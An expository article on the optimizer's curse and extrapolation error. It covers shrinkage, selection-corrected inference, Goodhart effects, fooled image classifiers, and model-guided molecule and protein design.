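Equal true values give the largest overestimate for a given amount of independent noise, but in that case the choice doesn't matter. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise of 1. A simulation error made their published figures for this case far too low, and they replaced them in a short note, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

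| Separation Δ | Overestimate as published in 2006 | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Checking 0.22 against the equation above would have revealed the mistake. At a separation of 1, the decision maker chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so the expected regret is at least 0.27. The expected overestimate can't be smaller than the expected regret, so it must also be at least 0.27.

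A good choice can still lead to a disappointing result. In the corrected figures, at a separation of 1, picking the highest estimate finds the best option almost three times in four, and no other rule that treats the three options alike would do better. Yet the result is on average half a standard deviation worse than the estimate. This is partly because the best option tends to be picked when its own error is favourable, so even when it is picked, its estimate is too high on average.

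### Unequal noise

When some estimates are noisier than others, picking the option with the highest estimate can mean choosing a worse option as well as overestimating its value. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labelled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the true number of coins plus an error, found by rolling two twenty-sided dice and subtracting the second roll from the first. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

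This result is typical. At least one of the nine labels will exceed 50 about 94% of the time, so someone who goes by the labels will nearly always pass over the best box. Adding more noisy boxes makes this mistake even more likely. The search favours the options we know least about, because only a large error can make a mediocre option look better than a good one.

A fitted model's predictions are noisier for inputs it has less data about. Suppose the yield doesn't depend on the dose of fertiliser at all, and a grower fits a straight line to noisy measurements. By chance, the line will slope slightly up or slightly down. Its prediction at any fixed dose is unbiased, since upward and downward slopes are equally likely. But a search for the highest predicted yield always picks the end of the allowed range where the line is higher. If the range extends a distance h on either side of the average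 dose in the data, and the slope has a standard error of s, the expected overestimate is about 0.8 × s × h, so doubling the range doubles the overestimate.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Bidders in auctions noticed this problem first, and it became known as the "winner's curse". When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives several examples. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four still earned part of the predicted profit. The same statistics apply when one person chooses among their own estimates with no rivals, although the outcome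 of an auction also depends on strategy, because each bidder sees only their own estimate and can bid below it to allow for the curse.

*The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital projects. In 1984, Harrison and March called the difference between the realised value and the estimate "postdecision surprise".

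Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently reached a similar result in 2007, which Gelman describes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. They studied a decision tree in which someone chooses between two options in each of many situations, then adds up the expected payoffs to value the whole plan. If the two options are always equally good, the payoff of the chosen one is overestimated on average by 0.56 times the noise. Averaging over a thousand situations makes the plan's estimated value more precise but does not reduce the overestimate.

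### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge before choosing. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated measurements of one option, but a decision maker has only one set of measurements and needs to know how good an option with those measurements is likely to be. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows that, with a normal prior and normal noise, an estimate that is unbiased over repeated measurements of one option is biased when averaged over the options that could have produced the same measurement, and vice versa.

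Suppose the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise in the estimate for option i is normal with standard deviation σᵢ. The average true value of an option with estimate Vᵢ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_i] = m + \alpha_i\,(V_i - m), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor αᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls each estimate towards the mean. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger for noisier estimates.

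Suppose an engineer is choosing between two new battery designs. Earlier designs of this type added 10 hours of running time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. Design A has an estimated gain of 30 hours, and the noise in that estimate has a standard deviation of 20 hours. Its factor is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so its corrected estimate is 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 hours. Design B has an estimated gain of 24 hours, with a noise standard deviation of 5 hours. Its factor is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, so its corrected estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 21.2 hours. The engineer should build B and expect a gain of about 21 hours.

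If the prior is right, picking the option with the highest corrected estimate does not bring back the overestimation. Each corrected estimate is the option's expected true value given all the data. Those data also determine which option wins, so learning the winner doesn't change any of the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and also proves that choosing by the corrected estimates yields, on average, a true value at least as high as choosing by the raw ones.

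If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order. The engineer would make the same choice but expect less from it.

### Where the prior comes from

In practice, the decision maker has to estimate m, τ and σ. Suppose ten options have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The correct shrinkage factor is 0.5. On average, the highest estimate will be about 2.18 above the mean, and that option's true value about 1.09 above it. An analyst who believes that τ is 2 will use a factor of 0.8 and predict 1.74, which is still too high by 0.65. An analyst who believes that τ is 0.5 will use a factor of 0.2 and be too low by the same amount. The factor depends only on the ratio of τ to σ, so assuming half the true noise causes the same error as assuming twice the true spread of values. If some options have noisier estimates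 than others, such mistakes can also change which option is chosen.

Leaving the estimates unshrunk still assumes a prior. The formula gives a factor of 1 when τ is infinite, which means that enormous true values are as plausible as ordinary ones. Very few people believe that about batteries. In the example with ten options, any factor between 0.5 and 1 leaves a smaller overestimate than no shrinkage.

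An analyst can also estimate much of the prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The variance of the estimates is roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise, so an analyst who knows the noise variance can subtract it. In the boxes of gold example, the nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. That leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, which gives a factor of 5/71.5, or 0.07. The corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is 49.4, slightly below the exact 50 on the first box, so the analyst correctly chooses the first box.

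Nine boxes are very few for estimating a variance, but the method can fail even with plenty of data. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested it in *Inference on Winners* by simulating a programme that selects neighbourhoods in 50 US regions by their estimated economic mobility. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it, because the true values weren't normally distributed. Its intervals contained the true value anywhere from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the region. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) uses a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the result depend less on the prior.

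Shrinkage seems worth using even with a rough prior if the aim is a better forecast. It is harder to defend when someone needs a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is.

### A second set of measurements

Fresh measurements remove the bias without requiring a prior. Suppose a decision maker has two independent, unbiased sets of estimates, A and B, picks the option with the highest A estimate, and uses its B estimate to judge its value. The errors in B did not affect the choice, so they still average zero for the chosen option.

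A second measurement gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate only if it plays no part in the choice. If a laboratory remeasures its top five candidates and reports the best of the five new readings, it has made a second selection. For five equally good candidates, that reading will be too high by an average of 1.16 times the standard deviation of the noise.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes the same trick in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. A standard method, Q-learning, updates its estimates using the highest estimated value among the next actions, and this value is too high on average. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it.

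Taking the second set from the existing data makes the choice worse. Andrews and colleagues simulated this based on JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 US sites. Choosing the best site from half the data instead of all of it lowered the chosen site's average true effect on earnings by $514, or more than a quarter.

### Inference on winners

Statisticians have recently worked on a way to keep all the data and correct for the selection afterwards. Without such a correction, ordinary confidence intervals can be badly wrong. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated ordinary 90% intervals around the highest of many estimates. The intervals contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of the simulations when the candidates had no true differences, 77.9% when the differences were moderate, and 88.8% when they were large.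 An ordinary 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations below the estimate, so it misses whenever the winner is overestimated by more than that. With 100 equal candidates, the chance that every error stays below 1.645 standard deviations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Andrews and colleagues correct for this by using the runner-up's estimate. An option wins only if its estimate is above the runner-up's, so they treat the winning estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below that point. Their corrected estimate is the true value that would put the observed estimate at the median of that distribution. If the winner's estimate is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimate is 2.97 when the runner-up is at 1, 2.69 when it is at 2, and about −3.8 when it is at 2.9.

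The last figure isn't a sensible forecast, because a narrow win is weak evidence and makes the corrected estimate extremely unstable. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, which also requires the answer to lie within a wider interval valid for all the options at once. In the neighbourhood data, the conventional estimate of the gain from moving to a selected area was 12.25 percentile points of adult income, with an average interval width of 1.13 points. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, with an average width of 3.58, and the purely conditional estimate was 8.19, with an average width of 21.46.

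In JOBSTART, correcting for the optimizer's curse made almost no difference. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500, while the other 12 sites showed little effect. When the Department of Labor tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. Some drop was to be expected, because in simulations with plausible true effects the winning site's effect was overestimated nearly 90% of the time, by almost $2,000 at the median. But San Jose's lead was so large that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the effects at the old and new sites really were different, though they had to reconstruct the standard errors, which the trial's report omitted.

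Researchers disagree about what an interval for the winner's true value should guarantee. Andrews and colleagues recommend intervals that contain the true value at least as often as stated, on average over all possible winners, unless there is a specific reason to ask for more. Neufeld and colleagues want that guarantee for each winner separately. In one of their simulations, one candidate had a true value of 4 and the rest had 0, and they widened the 90% intervals with the standard correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. A decision maker who relied on them would be most overconfident after a bad choice. The average guarantee may be enough for a company that runs hundreds of searches and cares about the total. Someone about to build a single design has more reason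 to want the stricter one, if the interval is narrow enough to be useful.

Newer methods are designed to give shorter intervals. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection and report choices nearly as good as those from ordinary ranking. They list top-ranked leaderboard models as one application. For randomised experiments, *Valuing Winners* (2026) proposes intervals that depend less on tuning parameters than resampling methods do.

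### What the optimizer's curse leaves out

All the candidates in these examples could be ordinary draws from P. The overestimate arises because choosing the option with the best estimate favours options whose errors happen to make them look better, even though each option's error averages zero. It can therefore occur without a shift in the inputs or a faulty model.

The proof doesn't apply to the grower with noiseless data. Her straight line would be wrong by the same amount at a dose of 3 in every repetition, so its prediction there is biased. This is extrapolation error, the model's error at inputs unlike any in its training data.

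Some authors use "winner's curse" for both problems. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and well calibrated, the historical treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample. The model predicts a large benefit from the optimised treatment, but the treatment achieves nothing, because the model has the wrong form and the search moves to treatments where the model predicts badly. The paper calls this a winner's curse, but the cause is the model's form, not noise in the estimates.

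The distinction affects which remedy works. Repeating each measurement four times halves the noise, and therefore the overestimate among equally good options. It would not help the grower, whose measurements had no noise.

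## Why predictions fail outside the data and why a search finds the failures

A model can have large extrapolation errors even when its data are plentiful and exact, because fitting only makes the predictions match the outcomes in the data. For inputs outside the data, the predictions depend on the form of the model and on arbitrary details of the fitting process. Models that fit the data equally well can therefore make completely different predictions for those inputs.

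### Equal on the data, different elsewhere

Suppose a winemaker wants to predict critics' scores from acidity and pH. She rescales them to A and H, so that the average wine has a value of 0 on each and most wines lie between −2 and 2. More acid means a lower pH, so H is close to −A in her data. She could predict how far a wine's score lies above the average with A, −H or 3A + 2H. If H were exactly −A, all three formulas would give the same prediction for every wine in the data and have the same test error on any number of further wines from P. But for a wine with A = 2 and H = 2, they predict 2, −2 and 10.

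In real data the relation between A and H is looser. If A + H has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first and third formulas typically differ by 0.2 for wines from P, but by 8 at the point (2, 2). Collecting more data distinguishes the formulas only slowly. If the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, a linear regression on 100 wines estimates the effect of A + H with a standard error of about 1, so its prediction at (2, 2) has a standard error of about 4. If the winemaker happens to have fitted the third formula, a search over all A and H between −2 and 2 will choose (2, 2).

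Neural networks have this freedom in many more directions. Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained 100 networks to predict how well variants of a small protein, GB1, bind to an antibody (*Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, 2023). The networks differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The training data covered nearly all variants with one or two mutations. The networks' predictions agreed closely for variants within two mutations of the natural protein. As more mutations were added, the predictions diverged, and some became so extreme that they were unlikely to be valid.

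The form of a model also affects what it predicts far from the data, and the data don't show which form is right there. A straight line keeps rising, as it did for the grower. A random forest averages decision trees that each predict the average outcome of the training points in a small region, so it can never predict more than the highest outcome in its data. A network of ReLU units eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the data.

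### A wine with high acidity and high pH

*Careful! Training Relevance is Real* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with wine. A producer has chemical measurements and critics' scores for many wines, fits a model to them, and searches for the combination of measurements with the highest predicted score. Shi and colleagues did this with a public data set with 11 attributes for each wine, including fixed acidity, pH, residual sugar and alcohol. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network, and used an optimisation solver to find the input with the highest predicted score under each model.

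The neural network recommended a wine with both high acidity and high pH. The two are negatively correlated in the data, as chemistry would suggest, and the wine lies far from the real ones. The linear regression recommended a wine that fit the correlation, but Shi and colleagues consider it arbitrary whether an unconstrained search finds such a wine. The forest's recommendation was mostly close to real wines.

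The producer may be unable to make the wine, and even if they can, they have no reason to trust the predicted score. Nobody made the wine, so the example shows an implausible recommendation, not a measured loss.

To measure the loss, Shi and colleagues used mathematical functions whose lowest value is known to be 0, and searched for the lowest prediction instead of the highest. They sampled 1,000 points around the true minimum, so the best answer was in the middle of the data. They then added noise to the function values and fitted the same three types of model. The search could choose any point that kept each variable within its range in the sample. On one function, with noise of constant size, the best data point had an average true value of 114. The points the search chose averaged 233 with the forest, 3,016 with the neural network and 10,721 with the linear regression. When the noise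 grew with the function value, the best data point was poor, at 3,757, and the network's choice was somewhat better, at 2,277.

The linear regression does so badly because a linear function on a box always has its lowest value at a corner, where every variable is at the edge of its range. There may be no data near that corner, even though each value on its own is ordinary.

### How maximisation selects the errors

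A model can be right about nearly every input outside its data and still fail in a search. Suppose the best design in the data is worth 3, and a million designs outside the data are all worth 0. The model correctly predicts 0 for all but 100 of the million. It predicts 5 for about 50 of those and −5 for the rest. Testing 100 of the million designs at random would have only a 1% chance of finding any error, but a search for the highest prediction will return one of the designs that the model overrates. The underrated designs do no harm here, since the search never proposes them.

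Gradient ascent can find overrated inputs without ranking any candidates, and image classifiers provided a famous early demonstration. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers between 0 and 255. A typical network turns them into a score $s_k$ for each of 1,000 classes, and then turns the scores into confidences that add up to 100%:

$$c_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

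To make an image that the network labels as a starfish, one can proceed as follows:

1. Start with any image, such as random noise.
2. Calculate how the starfish score would change if each of the 196,608 numbers rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, gives all these slopes in one pass.
3. Change every number a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when the confidence is high enough.

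The four steps change the image and keep the network's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. Nothing in these steps keeps the image similar to a photograph.

Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that near the current image, raising any one number by one unit changes the starfish score by either +0.0001 or −0.0001. If every number moves by one unit in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score changes by about 0.04. If every number moves by one unit in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 19.7. If all 1,000 scores were equal at first and the others stay the same, this raises the network's confidence in the starfish label from 0.1% to over 99.99%. A person would hardly notice either change to the image. Testing the network on images with random noise would not reveal how far the score can move.

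Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that show nothing recognisable but that networks label with near certainty. They used gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms, which don't need gradients. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, made random changes to one of these images, and replaced a class's image whenever the new one scored higher for that class. One of the networks read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced images that looked like television static but that this network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

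A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool by changing pixels independently. After 20,000 generations of the search, the network's median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. A second method, which produced regular patterns instead of static, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. This was similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

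The patterns often contained something typical of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. In photographs, red stitching on white usually comes with the rest of a baseball, so a network can classify photographs well without detecting the rest. Like the search for the best wine, the algorithm had separated features that occur together in the data. Many of the images also repeated an element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly.

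Some of these images also fooled a second network, even one with a different architecture, while others fooled only the network for which they had evolved. The networks therefore shared only some of their errors. Nguyen and colleagues also added the images to the training data as a separate class. The retrained digit networks learned to recognise them, but even after many rounds of retraining, evolution found new images that fooled the latest network.

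### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

The optimizer's curse and extrapolation error are both examples of Goodhart's law. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind the law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the correlation no longer holds. For example, the tallest people on record mostly owed their height to a hormonal disorder that makes sport difficult.

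The other two mechanisms depend less on a model's errors. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes them as causal Goodhart, where changing the proxy may fail to affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where other people game the proxy. The kiosk owner who raises the price of ice cream because sales were high on expensive days is an example of causal Goodhart.

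The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect, which *Embedded Agency* calls the easiest type to beat because the decision maker can shrink the estimates with Bayes' rule. Shrinkage offers little protection in the wine example, which is an extremal case. A shrinkage factor based on wines from P reflects how well predictions match scores for those wines, and the match may be much worse for the recommended wine.

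The two effects can be hard to tell apart. The disagreement among the 100 protein networks resembles noise because it depends on random starting values and averaging the networks' predictions reduces it. But more measurements of double mutants would not necessarily determine what the networks predict for variants with twenty mutations.

Even a very strong search does not necessarily make things worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that extremely large discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

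### The dispute over designed molecules

When a search returns a disappointing input, it isn't always clear which of the two effects is responsible. Drug researchers have argued over this since 2019, when Renz and colleagues published *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, which examined whether a search exploits features peculiar to the model it uses.

Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules with known activity against a protein target, split each set in half, and trained three random forests to predict activity. The optimisation model learned from the first half. The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed, and the data control learned from the second half. Each forest's score is the share of its trees that classify a molecule as active. Three different search algorithms then designed molecules to raise the optimisation model's score.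 That score rose, but the two control scores ended up much lower and sometimes fell during the search. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases of the particular model and its data.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that this conclusion holds only if ordinary molecules with a high optimisation score also have high control scores, which nobody had checked. They set aside a tenth of each data set, added close structural relatives of those molecules to get enough high scorers, and compared the three forests on them. In the data for one target, EGFR, the molecules that the optimisation model rated highest had scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2, even though no search had designed them.

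Langevin and colleagues used these comparisons to calculate a 95% range for the control scores expected at each level of the optimisation score. The control scores never fell below this range during the search. The researchers then created two tasks in which the forests agreed on held-out molecules, one by closely matching the two halves of the data and the other by making the forests less prone to fitting noise. In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimisation score throughout the search.

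The reply makes a good case that much of the original gap was a regressional effect. The data sets contained only 842, 667 and 842 molecules, and the EGFR set had just 40 active ones, so each forest trained on it learned from about twenty active molecules or fewer. Two forests trained on different active molecules can easily give their highest scores to different new molecules. The molecule that scores highest on one forest will then tend to score lower on the other, even if it is an ordinary draw from P.

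It is harder to rule out that the search also exploited the model, because results can stay within the expected range despite some exploitation. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that it may still occur. Their new tasks also started the search from held-out molecules of the same data set, while Renz and colleagues had started from a broad chemical database. Langevin and colleagues defend this change by arguing that a starting population that differs from the data set builds a distribution shift into the experiment. But the better agreement may come partly from the search staying closer to the data.

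Agreement between the forests doesn't show that a molecule works, either. In one of the tasks where all three scores agreed, a search algorithm produced molecules with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. All three forests use the same kind of 1,024-bit fingerprint, which records which small fragments a molecule contains. A chemically absurd molecule can have a plausible fingerprint, so a control model with the same kind of input is unlikely to detect the problem.

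Recent papers still raise the general concern. A 2025 review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, warns that molecule generators may exploit spurious correlations in the scoring function. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists a persistent failure in which the designed molecules maximise a learned score but do not achieve the intended effect.

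### Proteins at increasing distances from the data

Checking a design with a control model only compares one prediction with another. Fahlberg and colleagues instead made the designed proteins and measured them. Besides the 100 networks, they used a linear model, a simple fully connected network and a graph network that uses the protein's structure. All were trained on GB1 variants with one or two mutations. They used eight models in total, two of which combined the 100 networks, to search for the best variants with exactly 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. They kept 41 diverse designs for each model and distance, almost 2,000 in all, and tested in yeast cells whether each protein reached the cell surface and whether it bound the antibody.

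Every type of model produced working proteins with 5 and 10 mutations, up to five times as many mutations as in the training data. Beyond 10 mutations, the success rate fell sharply. Of the 20 designs selected for closer study, all five binders with 5 or 10 mutations gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations gave a weaker one. With 40 or 50 mutations, some designs still reached the cell surface, which suggests that they folded properly, but they didn't bind. A model's predictions can evidently remain useful for one property at distances from the training data where they fail for another.

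Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to which model would design the best proteins. On a separate set of measured variants with up to four mutations, the linear model predicted clearly worse than the others, and the graph network was the best at finding the top variants. In the design experiment, nearly all the linear model's proteins with 5 and 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein, while few of the graph network's designs with 10 mutations did. The linear model and the simple network combined mutations that were each beneficial on their own. The more complex networks also relied on interactions between mutations, which gave their searches more opportunities to find errors.

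Combining the 100 networks helped. A search that used their median prediction, or a low percentile of their predictions, did about as well as the linear model at 5 and 10 mutations. If one network overrates a design because of its random starting values, the others usually don't, so the median changes little.

The successful designs gave a stronger binding signal than the natural protein, but the concentration of antibody needed for binding was not significantly different. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original measurements partly reflected how slowly the antibody detaches. If so, the models had learned to improve what the assay measured, which differs from the intended property. That mismatch is a separate problem from extrapolation error.

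A small laboratory test shows that predictions can also fail closer to the training data. Bell, Bigge and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient GFP variant design with a simple neural network ensemble*, combined five networks trained on 51,716 variants of a green fluorescent protein. The ensemble predicted brightness well for variants with up to eight mutations. They then generated 1,000 random variants with four mutations each, and made five with the highest predictions and five with lower ones. Three of the top five were almost dark. Three of the ten variants were at least as bright as the original protein, and two of those came from the lower group.

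Ten proteins are too few to show that the ranking was useless. The assay also differed from the one used for the training data, and the brightest control from that data set turned out dimmer than the original protein. Six of the ten variants fluoresced, although the ensemble's average prediction for the 1,000 candidates was below the threshold for visible fluorescence. The predictions may therefore have helped find working proteins without identifying the best of them.

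### High-dimensional inputs

Extrapolation is unreliable, yet models with thousands of features often predict new draws from P well, even though nearly all of those draws require extrapolation. With 1,000 training points and 1,000 independent, continuous features, a new draw has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within the range of the data on any one feature, but only about a 13.5% chance of doing so on all of them. Even fewer draws fall within the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points.

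This objection does show that being outside the hull is a poor definition of being far from the data. Ordinary test points are outside it too, so the test error already includes the model's mistakes there. It matters more whether an input differs from the data in a way that affects the prediction and that the data did not determine, as A + H does for the wines. Draws from P differ from the training points in many directions at once, and the resulting errors often cancel. A search moves in the direction that raises the prediction. In the example with 196,608 pixel values, this changed the score by 19.7 instead of 0.04.

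Studies of proteins support both parts of this answer. Wagner (2024), in *Genotype sampling for deep-learning assisted experimental mapping*, trained networks on a data set of more than 260,000 measured protein variants. The networks could explain over 90% of the variance in fitness, and training on a random sample of about 1,000 variants was enough to reach 90% of that performance. These figures measure average performance on variants of the same kind as the training data, so a model that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained can still be badly wrong about the variant it ranks first.

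### Built-in structure

So few measurements can be enough because the relation between a protein's sequence and its function is simpler than the number of possible sequences suggests. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer et al., 2022) calculates that a fluorescent protein of 222 amino acids has about 10¹¹⁰ variants with 48 mutations. A model that adds up the effects of single mutations has only 222 × 19 = 4,218 effects to estimate for a protein of that length, yet such models explained 59% to 82% of the variance in brightness, depending on the protein. A commentary on the work, *Lighting up protein design*, concludes that protein design doesn't require knowing how large sets of mutations interact, though it adds that some variants predicted to work did not fluoresce.

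A model can extrapolate a long way where this kind of structure holds. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* (2022) describes an algorithm that learned mostly from ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as enzymes) with few mutations but could also predict distant variants. The study attributes much of the landscape's shape to simple, low-order interactions.

Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend deliberately building such knowledge into the model. Some of it is exact. For instance, rotating a protein doesn't change its properties, so a model of protein structures can treat all rotations as equivalent. Other knowledge, such as that complex interactions are rare, is only approximately true and should influence the model without being strictly enforced. Because this knowledge doesn't come from the training data, it can remain valid far from those data. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect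 models based on physics to be about equally accurate everywhere, while learned models are more accurate near their training data and less accurate elsewhere. They describe a method that combines the two according to how uncertain the learned model is.

Building more structure into a model may require more measurements. *D-LIM*, a neural network for interactions between genes, predicts fitness from inferred biochemical quantities, such as enzyme activity. To extrapolate, researchers measure the real quantity for some single mutations and fit a curve that links it to the inferred one. They can then predict the fitness of new combinations of mutations within a certain range beyond the training data.

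In medicine the mechanism is often unknown. In *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025), Yao, Bastani and colleagues therefore leave the predictive model unchanged and use a language model that draws on medical textbooks and databases to propose treatments.

Structure helps only if it is correct. The winemaker could replace pH with a value calculated from acidity, so that a search could not combine high acidity with high pH. But a straight line is also a strong structural assumption, and it led the grower to the worst available dose despite a low test error.

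### The need to leave the data

Staying close to the training data avoids extrapolation error but limits what a search can find. Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that a protein with a property value nobody has observed must have a new sequence, so any design method has to consider sequences away from the training data, where the model is least trustworthy.

Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, prove a related limit for designs with several objectives, such as the cost and efficiency of a motor. The ideal designs are those that nobody can improve on one objective without making another worse. Let s be the average squared distance between a set of designs' outcomes and the ideal outcomes. Then

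$$s_{\text{new}} \ge s_{\text{data}} - d,$$

where d measures how far the distribution of outcomes has moved from that of the data. A generator that merely reproduces the data has d = 0 and gets no closer to the ideal on average. On eight standard test problems, the best method that searched a fitted model came closer to the ideal outcomes than the best generative method, which tended to stay nearer the data. These problems use mathematical functions, so the result may not carry over to proteins or drugs.

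The inequality concerns outcomes, and better outcomes don't always require unfamiliar inputs. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the best point was in the middle of the data. Noise and gaps between the measurements had hidden points better than any in the sample, and a search that stayed close to the data often found them.

The dilemma is also a matter of degree. Fannjiang and Listgarten contrast a protein that melts one degree higher with one that catalyses a reaction no known protein can. They think machine learning may already be close to reliable for modest improvements, but that radical novelty is much harder to reach. Fahlberg and colleagues found that the useful range for GB1 extended to about ten mutations, which they could establish only by making proteins well beyond that range.

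## What low test error can and cannot guarantee about the chosen input

A low test error does limit how wrong a model can be, on average, about the inputs a search returns. How tight the limit is depends on how far the search moves from P. The density ratio v measures this. Weighting the losses under P by v gives the average loss under the search's distribution $Q_D$, and since losses are never negative, replacing v by its largest value can only raise that average:

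$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_D}[\text{loss}] \;\le\; \max_x v(x)\,\cdot\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}].$$

If the search makes no input more than 20 times as likely as it was under P, the average loss on its inputs is at most 20 times the true average loss under P. If the search puts all its probability on one point of a continuous range, no such factor exists, and the true average loss under P does not limit the loss at that point.

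Squared errors give a tighter bound. The average absolute error under $Q_D$ is at most √ρ times the root-mean-square error under P, where ρ is the average of v² under P. Suppose the grower draws 100 doses at random from the range of her data and takes the one with the highest prediction. The largest density ratio is 100 and the line's average absolute error is 0.064, so the simple bound is 6.4. With ρ ≈ 50 and a root-mean-square error of 0.075, the tighter bound is 0.53. The line's prediction at the chosen dose is actually too high by 0.16 on average.

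So the bounds can be very loose, but nobody can improve them much without knowing more about the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this for language models. A base model generates candidate answers, and a learned reward with mean squared error ε² on those answers guides the choice between them. Let C be the value of ρ for some better way of answering, so that C is large when the base model rarely gives the better answers. For any selection method and any permitted C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method's regret relative to the better way of answering is at least

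$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With C = 400 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, this is 0.25. Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so a tighter measure might allow stronger guarantees.

A test set can also miss a region entirely. If none of 1,000 test points falls in a region specified beforehand, we can be 95% confident only that the region holds less than about 0.3% of P, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A search can pick all its inputs from that region. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million test points.

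### The largest error and the regret

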